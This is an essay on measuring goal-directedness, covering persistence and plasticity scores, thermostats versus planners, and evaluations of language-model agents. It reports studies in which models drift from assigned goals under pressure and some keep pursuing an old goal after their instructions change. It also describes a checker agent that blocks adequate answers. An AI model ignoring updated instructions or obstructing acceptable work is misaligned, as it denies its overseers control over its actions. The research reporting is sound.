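In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimetres apart. The person started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time. On average, he first felt the warmth about four units from the source.

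The table shows the results at a selection of distances.

| Distance from the source (units) | Good moves | All moves | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89 | 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3–4 | 85 | 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 4–5 | 54 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 8–9 | 19 | 38 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 11–12 | 13 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 13–14 | 4 | 10 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| 15–16 | 6 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

At distances up to 12 units, P ranged from about 0.08 to 0.47 and was clearly higher where the person could feel the heat. The extreme values beyond 12 units come from very few moves.

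P was also above zero at distances where he could feel nothing. Lee and McShea think this is because he could see the edges of the plate and avoided them to explore new areas, which tended to take him closer to the source. R accounts for moves an edge makes impossible, but not for moves a sensible searcher avoids. A positive P therefore does not always mean the system is responding to its goal.

The slope of path length against distance was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. This score is low partly because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. A source three units across and four units up is five units away, but even a perfect searcher needs seven steps to reach it. If every source were in a similar position, a perfect searcher's Q would be 0.71, about the same as the bacteria's higher score. Lee and McShea say that Q should ideally account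 for the structure of the space, but they leave this for later work.

### What the two demonstrations support

At face value, the measurements suggest that the person was more persistent and less plastic than the bacteria. Lee and McShea reject this comparison because both measures depend on the surroundings as well as the organism. For example, a person immersed in the bacteria's channel would be trying not to drown. A fair comparison would need two tasks alike in the respects that matter to each species, which would be hard to design. It is easier to compare two related species of migrating bird, or the same people when rested and when tired.

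The first of Lee and McShea's two general conclusions is that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, because the person's persistence varied with his distance from the heat and the bacteria's plasticity varied with the position of the finishing line. The person's results support this well, since his P was roughly twice as high just inside the range of the heat as just outside it.

The second conclusion is that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, much as some psychologists think there are several kinds of intelligence. They cite the bacteria's low P and high Q and the person's high P and low Q. But these values are high or low only relative to each other, a comparison they reject. The bacteria's high Q may also be due to the missing paths. The man who zigzags and the woman who takes occasional long strides are better evidence, because they show that the two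 measures can differ even when the goal and surroundings are the same.

The measures have other limits. They do not apply to a rabbit running away from a fox, since the rabbit has no destination, or to thoughts that nobody can observe. The goal must stay in roughly the same place, and the system must keep responding in the same way, which excludes an animal that learns during the experiment. The researcher has to know where the goal and the boundaries are, and needs many paths that start at different distances from the goal. P also ignores the length of each move. The measures can apply to more than movement through physical space, and Lee and McShea suggest using them for the temperature of a house or successive generations of cleaning robots.

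Neither measure solves the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup creeps straight down to the bottom from any point on the side. Every move brings it closer and its path is as short as the bowl allows, so it scores 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria and the person.

### Path measures for artificial agents

AI researchers have a measure that resembles Q. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, describes "success weighted by path length", which researchers have used since 2018 for agents that navigate through buildings. Each successful attempt scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, and each failure scores zero. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres and an agent makes four attempts. It travels 10 metres on the first, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, and never arrives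 on the fourth. The scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.44.

This measure avoids two of the problems with Q. Failures lower the score instead of dropping out of the data, and each path is compared with the shortest one the walls allow, not with a straight line. But it combines how often an agent arrives and how direct its path is in one number, so an agent that arrives directly on half its attempts and fails on the rest gets the same score as one that always arrives by a path twice as long as necessary.

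In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring P. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Their main measure was the share of moves consistent with an optimal route, which is like G/N without the correction for chance. The share fell as the grids became larger and more maze-like. It also fell with distance from the goal, at least up to 20 steps.

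They then swapped the start and the goal, and also rotated and reflected the grids. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence of plasticity across starting positions, but the tests did not show whether the model could find a new route if a wall appeared halfway. They also stopped each attempt at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, so an agent that recovered slowly from a mistake counted as failing.

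Another test used a key as a distraction. In some grids the model needed the key to open a door, and it fetched the key every time. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The distraction made its path less direct, but the model still reached the goal in almost 99 per cent of these attempts.

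### Predicting choices from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give an exact formula for the prediction-based definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes left or right.

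To calculate its score, they first imagine mice that pursue the cheese with every degree of skill, from hopeless to perfect, and are otherwise as random as possible. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β/(e^β + e^(−β))

where β represents its skill. They then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for a coin toss.

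If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model has a β of about 0.69 and also predicts 80 per cent. The score is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

| Behaviour of the mouse | Score for getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
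| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left gets a score of zero because its behaviour is predictable but the cheese does not help to predict it. Like Sommerhoff's definition, the measure rewards a match between response and circumstance. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum because the measure also allows negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result could give such behaviour a negative score.

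They also proved that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence, and that rescaling the value of the goal does not change the score. In a simulated grid, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four while the agent continued to behave optimally. The score for reaching the target fell because more behaviors would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. This resembles Flint's and Yudkowsky's requirement that the target be small.

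The measure does not distinguish between kinds of flexibility. The mouse scores by succeeding in two different circumstances, which is a small amount of plasticity. If a draught sometimes blew it sideways, its later moves would also count, as evidence of persistence. But the measure weights each situation by how often it occurs, so if nothing disturbs the mouse, its score does not depend on how it would have responded. Two mice that behave alike in almost every situation can still have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the maze.

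The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. A researcher can avoid this by choosing an outcome outside the system, such as who gets the cheese.

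### Whether language models use their abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may fail to find cheese however hard it looks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this kind of inability from a lack of goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

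(actual result − random result)/(result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing the blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. Given how accurately it can measure blocks, the model should manage 18, but it builds a tower of 17. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. Like P, this formula subtracts what chance would achieve and divides by the largest possible improvement on it. But a system with limited abilities can score 1 here by using them fully, even if its behaviour falls short of the perfection that P requires for a perfect score.

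The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. Each measurement of a block contained a random error, but there was no limit on the number of measurements. To estimate each model's ability, the team first asked it only to find the height of one block. They then used its errors to simulate how well it would choose blocks in the larger task if it measured them just as carefully.

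Most models did worse than these simulations. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it also had to build something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not enough to match the simulations. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks.

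Gemini models generally did better when the team led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task. This suggests that longer conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall. But the method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. A model that was equally careless on both would appear fully goal-directed but not very able.

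This measures effort rather than persistence or plasticity. One of the main tasks did include perturbations. The model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of its actions turned into random ones. But the score combines the model's recovery from these random actions with the quality of its plan.

A smaller test came closer to measuring persistence. The team asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, the models that built higher towers on average also scored higher on the main tasks. Starting again is persistent in Nagel's sense, though it requires no new method.

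### Drifting away from a goal

Models may also start a long task well but gradually do something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and studied it in a simulated investment firm. They told a language model to manage the firm's shares with one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Over 30 quarters, the model received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, maximising profit. For example, a pension fund might complain about its returns, but nobody directly told the model to change its goal.

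The first score, drift, measures how much this pressure reduces the share of money that a model invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree. With a brief statement of the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more emphatic instruction to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly.

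This score measures how well a model resists pressure, but not whether it recovers after a lapse. Suppose two models have the same budget in each of ten quarters and would invest all of it correctly without pressure. One invests everything wrongly for two quarters and correctly for the other eight. The other invests a fifth of its budget wrongly in every quarter. Both have a drift of 0.2, but only the first has returned to investing correctly.

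A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model returns to its original goal. The model was instructed to pursue profit temporarily, then go back to reducing emissions once the firm had reached a certain value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models tended to do worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. Arike and colleagues measured this failure to sell separately, from what the model still held at the end, so a model that sold its old shares slowly but completely would score zero for failure to sell.

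They also investigated why longer detours caused more drift. Replacing the detour with an equally long stretch of meaningless text had little effect on most models. Filling it with examples of the model giving meaningless replies had a larger effect, which suggests that models tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

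*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a drift score that returns to zero when a model fully corrects a mistake. The score is the proportion of invested money that is in the wrong shares at a given moment, provided the model has invested its whole budget. Under the original pressure, models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no drift.

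Each model then received the record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal, and continued for ten more. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it.

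Of all these experiments on language models, this is the clearest test of persistence, because each model begins off course and the score measures whether it returns. The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, nearly all the newer models recovered from a similar inherited record. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. A model may therefore fail to recover partly because it lacks the ability, the problem that Everitt and colleagues tried to solve.

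One of their tests instead measured Flint's retargetability, the capacity to pursue a new target equally well after a small change. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in a model's original instructions from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They counted this as a failure because the models ignored their new instructions, but the same behavior was highly persistent with respect to the old goal.

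*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for cases in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For example, when several models share a task, one that checks answers may keep rejecting answers that are already good enough. The checker persists in its subgoal of letting no doubtful answer through, so the group may not finish the task. A model can therefore score high on persistence while the system it belongs to scores low.

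## Whether the criteria separate thermostats from planners

A thermostat and a planner can have the same goal, so one can expose both to the same disturbances and see which ones each overcomes. Suppose the goal is to keep a house between 19°C and 21°C. The house loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its boiler supplies at most 5 kW. The thermostat switches the boiler on and off according to a sensor in the hall.

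The planner is a woman who lives in an identical house with the same boiler and thermostat. She also has a wood stove, a kitchen thermometer and a weather forecast, and she knows roughly how much gas the house uses. Both houses start at 20°C, and it is 0°C outside except during the frost. The figures for the broken boiler and the frost assume that each house stores 4 kilowatt-hours of heat per degree.

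| Disturbance | Thermostat | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night | Runs the boiler 80 per cent of the time and holds 20°C | Leaves the thermostat to do the same |
| Open window that doubles the heat loss | Runs the boiler without a break, but the house cools towards 12.5°C | Shuts the window |
| Broken boiler | Stays switched on while the house cools to about 13°C in eight hours | Lights the stove |
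| Sensor that reads 3 degrees too high | Holds the house at 17°C | Notices that the house is using too little gas, checks the kitchen thermometer and turns the dial to 23°C |
| Forecast of six hours at −10°C from midnight | Runs the boiler without a break once the frost arrives, but the house falls to 18.7°C | Starts heating at half past seven, reaches 21°C by midnight and is still at 19.4°C at six |

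A thermostat can keep a house at 20°C on a cold night but not with a window open, though it could cope with that if it were 10°C outside. It is still persistent in Nagel's sense, because he required a persistent system to compensate only within limits. It is also plastic, because it brings the house to 20°C from a range of starting temperatures. The thermostat and the planner are therefore both goal-directed by these criteria alone.

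The criteria can still rank the thermostat and the planner. The planner overcomes a wider range of disturbances, has more ways of doing so and acts on a prediction. The ranking is easy here because she can handle every disturbance the thermostat can. If she had to switch the boiler by hand, she might sleep through a cold night while the thermostat responded within minutes. Each would then do better against some disturbances, and the ranking would depend on which ones mattered more.

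The comparison is not entirely fair, because part of the planner's advantage comes from having more equipment. She could not have replaced the boiler's heat without the stove. The rest of her advantage comes from knowing what each piece of equipment does. She needs only the boiler and the forecast to prepare for the frost, and a motor on the window would not help the thermostat without something to control when it closes the window.

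With the faulty sensor, the thermostat is just as persistent, but at the wrong temperature. If someone warms the house to a true 20°C, the thermostat lets it cool to 17°C again. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in living things, which respond to markers of a condition rather than to the condition itself. For example, platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a wound normally exposes to the blood. Clots can therefore form when they should not and block an artery. The planner depends on markers too, but unlike the thermostat, she can check one against another. She might still never discover the fault if the kitchen thermometer and the gas meter were also wrong.

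### Feedback and orders of prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked behaviour in a similar way in 1943. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. This helps explain why prediction is so prominent in their classification.

| Type of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example |
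|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy | A thrown object |
| Active but purposeless | It has no particular final condition | A clock |
| Purposeful without feedback | No signals from the goal correct the movement once it starts | A frog striking at a fly |
| Feedback without prediction | The object follows the goal's present position | An amoeba following a moving source |
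| First-order prediction | The animal predicts one path | A cat running to where a mouse will be |
| Second-order prediction | The thrower predicts two paths | A person throwing a stone at a moving target |
| Higher-order prediction | More has to be predicted | A person shooting with a bow |

The classification excludes the marble in a bowl at the first step because the marble is passive. The thermostat's place depends on whether the system includes the boiler. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a soaring bird as passive because it controls energy that remains outside it, and a thermostat on its own does the same with the boiler's heat. The thermostat and boiler together are active and belong with the amoeba. When the planner prepares for the frost, she predicts both the weather and how fast the house will cool, so she belongs with the stone-thrower.

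But orders of prediction capture only part of her advantage. Lighting the stove after the boiler has failed requires no prediction of a path, yet the thermostat cannot do anything like it. And an engineer could program a controller to use a weather forecast and the same cooling formula, which would give it second-order prediction but no other new ability. A low order may also reflect an animal's senses rather than its intelligence. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that a bloodhound does not predict when it follows a trail, because scent gives it information about place but not time. They admit that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and defend the scheme partly because it suggests a series of increasingly complex tests of behaviour.

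### A lookup table that copies the planner

A ranking by behaviour gives the same rank to any two systems that behave alike, even if they work in completely different ways. Suppose an engineer replaces the planner with a table. Every quarter of an hour, the table receives one of 100 possible reports about the house and the weather. For every possible series of reports so far that day, it lists the action the planner would take. A day has 96 reports, so the table needs 100⁹⁶, or 10¹⁹², entries for the last quarter of an hour alone. Nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if it existed, it would light the stove when the boiler broke and start heating before a frost, and for that day it would be exactly as persistent and plastic as the planner.

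*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes mechanistic from behavioural goal-directedness. A system is mechanistically goal-directed if it can be divided into a goal and a process that looks for ways to achieve that goal. It is behaviourally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it predicts what it does. The planner is goal-directed in both senses, while the table is so only in the behavioural sense.

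The essay compares this to a result about automata, idealised machines that move between a finite number of states as they read an input. A deterministic automaton has only one possible next state at each step, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts an input if any of the resulting paths succeeds. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which accepts the same inputs but may need far more states. To accept every string of 0s and 1s whose tenth digit from the end is 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. The lookup table's size is a more extreme case of the same trade-off.

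One reader of the essay replied that if two mechanisms behave alike in all situations, the difference between them is irrelevant, but that in practice they behave alike only in the situations someone has tested. The reader is right about prediction. If the table covered every possible series of reports, anyone could predict how warm the house would be by treating the table as a planner. But any table small enough to build has gaps. If a neighbour offers to lend a fan heater and no report covers this, the planner can accept the offer, while the table has no entry for it.

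The two also differ in how easy they are to retarget. To keep the house at 18°C instead, the planner changes one number and works out the rest, whereas the engineer has to rewrite a vast number of the table's entries. Behaviour alone therefore does not establish that a system is planning now, since the table's behaviour comes from planning that someone did when working out its entries.

### Missing and impossible goals

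The thermostat and the table both bear on whether the criteria are sufficient for having a goal. Other cases suggest that the criteria are not necessary either, because a system can pursue something it never reaches. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots each time it turns. Each overshoot makes it turn back harder, so its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. The machine steers towards the light throughout, though it would be hard to find a successful run that showed this.

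In Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it, so feedback from the goal cannot guide the cat. The same is true of a search for the Holy Grail. An observer also cannot tell from the crouching alone whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird. The usual answer is that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared.

Tugby explains why this answer is hard to turn into a definition. Suppose the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, which it prefers, whenever a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. The definition could require the cat's psychology to stay the same, but Scheffler's second difficulty would remain. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too, although it is not waiting for cream. Adding "unless something prevents it" does not help if we can identify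 what prevents success only by seeing that success does not follow.

A better test of what the cat is waiting for is to find out what its crouching depends on. If the cat leaves when someone fills the hole with plaster, this is evidence that it was waiting for something to come out. If it stays when someone moves its cream bowl from the kitchen to the garden, it was probably not waiting for cream. Neither test requires a mouse to be present. The tests do not fully settle the cat's goal, since it might be waiting for any small animal, but they give better evidence than its readiness to chase whatever turns up.

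Ehring's example is a bird of prey that regularly misses the vital spot and wounds its victims without killing them. The bird's goal is supposed to be killing, but its actual and hypothetical behaviour fits the goal of wounding. Other evidence might help here too, since a bird that attacks a wounded animal again but leaves a dead one alone behaves as if it wants to kill.

Ehring's bird could kill if its aim improved, but some goals are impossible to achieve. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent more than twenty years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. When the mathematician John Wallis pointed out his mistakes, Hobbes produced new constructions. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists. Hobbes was persistent and tried many methods, but his goal had no basin of attraction,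 because no starting point or change of circumstances would have led to success.

A thermostat can also have a goal out of its reach, as when someone sets the dial to 30°C but the boiler can heat the house only to 25°C because it is 0°C outside. The thermostat would reach 30°C on a 10°C night, so a definition based on what would happen in other circumstances can identify its goal. Hobbes could not have reached his goal in any circumstances. Saying that his real goal was a construction that satisfied him, which he did reach, doesn't explain why he gave up a construction when he accepted that it contained a mistake. It was a mistake only in relation to the task he had set himself, and to find out what that task was, we have to read what he wrote.

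Persistence may not be necessary even for goals within reach. Okasha points out that people sometimes pursue a goal briefly and then choose another one or give up. When the boiler breaks, the planner might put on a thick jumper instead of lighting the stove. She wanted a warm house because she wanted to be warm, and the jumper keeps her warm. She is then less persistent than the thermostat about the temperature of the house, but she gives up because she can compare goals, which the thermostat cannot do. Anyone ranking the two by persistence therefore has to specify which of her goals they mean.

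### Devaluing the outcome

Hobbes had a goal because he could represent one, but representing a goal does not clearly separate planners from thermostats. Okasha thinks an inner representation of the goal is the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common. A system may, for example, compare this representation with its actual state and then change that state. A thermostat also fits this description. The dial stands for the desired temperature, the bend of the metal strip stands for the actual one, and the switch responds to the difference.

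Tugby doubts that simple systems literally have representations. If he is right, anyone proposing a theory of represented goals has to say what a representation involves beyond a thermostat's dial setting. Psychologists may not have a ready answer, since Hommel (2022) observes in *GOALIATH* that there is no mechanistic theory of what goals are.

Psychologists have a test that does not require looking for a representation directly. In an experiment that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. The lever usually delivers no food during the test, so the rat cannot learn from eating it again that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If the rat now presses less, it must have combined what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food,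 whereas if it presses as often as before, it is acting out of habit.

The equivalent for a house is to remove the reason for heating it. If everyone goes away for a week, the planner turns the heating down, even if she has never left the house empty before. An ordinary thermostat keeps heating the empty rooms until someone turns the dial. A thermostat with a motion sensor would pass this test, but only because an engineer had anticipated empty rooms. It would still fail if the reason for turning the heating down were new, such as a doctor's advice to sleep in a cooler room. The devaluation test is therefore more convincing when neither training nor design has already linked the change in value to the response.

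Dickinson also requires an animal to be sensitive to the causal connection between its action and the reward. If food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. He argues that rats meet both requirements. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn new connections of this kind.

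Flexible behaviour is a poor substitute for these tests. The hunting spider *Portia* appears to survey the terrain carefully, then takes detours that put its prey out of sight. According to research that Okasha describes, it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Its route is plastic, but the detour is not evidence that the spider represented the route beforehand.

Hill and colleagues object to including a represented goal in the definition of goal-directedness. Biologists are still investigating whether birds build nests by simple rules or with the help of memory and learning. If only the second kind counted as goal-directed, philosophers would have decided in advance which explanation such behaviour must have. This is a good reason to keep representation out of the definition, but not to ignore it when distinguishing planners from thermostats, because that distinction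 is about how they work.

### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that resembles Dickinson's second requirement. Under their definition, an agent would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

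They explain the test with a mouse on ice, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The first term covers moving right when the cheese is on the right, and the second covers slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The table shows what happens if an experimenter changes the ice or moves the cheese.

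| Mouse moves as it chooses | Cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch from right to left after either change, but it can do this only if it knows about the change, so the experimenter has to let it learn from repeated trials. The test can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means.

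Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater now cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder and keeps the heater on. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful actions, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once training has stopped.

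The test does not separate all thermostats from planners. A planner would soon notice that switching the machine on makes the house colder and would leave it off, which the original thermostat cannot do. But an engineer could add a few instructions so that the thermostat checks after ten minutes whether the room has become warmer, and reverses the switch if it has not. The improved thermostat would adapt to a heater that cools, though not to one that dries the air or rings a bell. Adapting to changed effects is a matter of degree too, and the planner differs from the improved thermostat in how many such changes she can cope with. In the language of dynamical systems, the test perturbs the rule by which the system evolves, whereas a cold night perturbs only its state.

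The lookup table is a harder case. Its entries never change, so it seems to resemble the policy of an AI system after training. But if its reports include evidence that the boiler now cools the house, the matching entry would be to switch the boiler off. If "policy" means the complete rule linking every possible history to an action, the table's policy stays the same, and the planner's might too, because she would always have responded to such evidence this way. If "policy" means what the system does in a given room on a given day, both adapt. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes and how finely the researcher divides them.

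### A difference of degree or of kind

The strongest evidence that thermostats and planners differ in degree is that an engineer can improve a thermostat one step at a time. A forecast and a cooling formula prepare it for frost. A second sensor reveals faults in the first, a motor shuts the window, and an electric heater takes over when the boiler fails. With a rule for using each device, the thermostat overcomes all five disturbances in the house, yet no single addition turns it into a planner. McShea and Babcock warn more generally against treating questions about teleology as either-or. Okasha thinks there may be no sharp line between real and apparent intentions, but adds that there can still be clear cases of each.

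López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue for a firmer boundary in a different place. They object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable or return to an earlier state, so persistence does not distinguish a system with its own standards from one whose purpose comes from outside. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, while the parts of an organism help to maintain the organism. In their account, agency begins when such an organism can anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. This puts the woman on one side, but it could leave a program that plans the heating on the same side as the thermostat, because someone else also chose the program's goal. The boundary depends on where a goal comes from, so it does not identify which systems plan.

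A better case that planners differ in kind from thermostats starts with a disturbance the engineer did not foresee. Suppose a power cut stops the boiler, the window motor and the electric heater. The improved thermostat has no rule for this. The planner knows that burning wood produces heat and that the stove needs no electricity, so she can work out that she should light it, even if she has never done so before. She chooses among actions by predicting their results, including actions that nobody has paired with the problem. Some systems may do this better than others, but a system either chooses in this way or does not.

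This difference is in the mechanism, and the behaviour may still differ only in degree. A careless planner with an empty woodshed may keep the house colder than the improved thermostat does. Someone choosing a heating system for ordinary winters can compare the two by the disturbances they overcome. Knowing which of them can plan helps to predict what they will do in their first power cut.

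## AI pipelines that retry after failure

A pipeline that repairs software can contain both a loop as simple as a thermostat and a model that plans. Suppose a program misreads some dates and therefore fails some of its tests. (A test runs the program on a known input and compares its output with the expected answer.) The pipeline asks a language model to edit the faulty file, applies the edit and runs the tests. If any test still fails, the next step depends on the design:

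- One attempt: the pipeline reports the failure and stops.
- Identical retries: it discards the edit and sends the model the same request again, up to five attempts in all.
- Retries with the error message: it adds the failed edit and the test output to the next request, but still asks for an edit to the same file.
- Fixed fallback: after two failed edits, it asks the model to leave the file alone and write a replacement in a new one.
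- Replanning: a model reads the test output and chooses the next step, which may be one that the pipeline's builder never listed.

### What each design achieves

Suppose each edit has a 0.3 chance of making the tests pass, independently of earlier edits. Five edits all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17, so retrying in the same way succeeds within five edits with probability 0.83.

The attempts can differ because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) switched this randomness off, so the same request always produced the same output. An identical retry then repeats the same wrong edit, and five attempts are no better than one unless something outside the model has changed, such as a dropped network connection being restored.

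Attempts are also not independent if one obstacle affects them all. Suppose that in half of the tasks the faulty file is locked, so no edit can work. Five identical attempts then succeed on 0.5 × 0.83, or 0.42, of all tasks. A builder who measured only first attempts would find a success rate of 0.15 and, assuming independence, would expect five attempts to raise it to 1 − 0.85⁵, or 0.56.

Now suppose each attempt to create a replacement file also has a 0.3 chance of success, whether or not the original is locked. If the pipeline switches after two failed edits, it has three attempts left. On tasks with a locked file, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. On the others, it still has five attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of success, so it succeeds on 74% of all tasks.

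| Design | File unlocked | File locked | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Identical retries | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Retries with the error message | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Fixed fallback after two failures | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Replanning | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The third row assumes that the error message raises each later edit's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. The messages still help much less than the fallback, because even a better edit fails if the file is locked. Two failures also raise the probability of a lock from 0.5 to 0.67, so a third edit has only a 0.10 chance of success, compared with 0.3 for a replacement.

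The last row assumes that the model recognises the lock from the first failure. A fixed fallback that switched after one failure would also reach 0.80, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. A pipeline that wrote a replacement file from the start would reach 0.83. Replacing the file works equally well on every task, so the pipeline doesn't need to find out what is wrong.

The difference is larger if the two routes fail on different tasks. Suppose the file is locked in half of the tasks, and in the other half the tests load the original file by name, so a replacement is useless. The pipeline that switches methods after two failures succeeds on 0.66 of the tasks with a lock and 0.51 of the others, an average of 0.58. The replanning pipeline uses the same two methods but chooses between them according to the fault. It switches at once when it finds a lock and otherwise keeps editing, and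 it still reaches 0.80.

### The designs and the criteria

The designs differ in which disturbances they overcome, how many routes they have and how much of their response depends on the failure.

| Design | Persistence | Plasticity of route | What depends on the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | None | Nothing |
| Identical retries | Overcomes faults that pass and unlucky edits | Only random variation | Whether to continue |
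| Retries with the error message | Also overcomes mistakes that the message reveals | Different edits to one file | Whether to continue and what to edit |
| Fixed fallback | Also overcomes a locked file | Two routes | Whether to continue and, by a count, when to switch |
| Replanning | Overcomes any fault the model can find a way round | As many routes as the model can devise | Whether to continue and the whole next plan |

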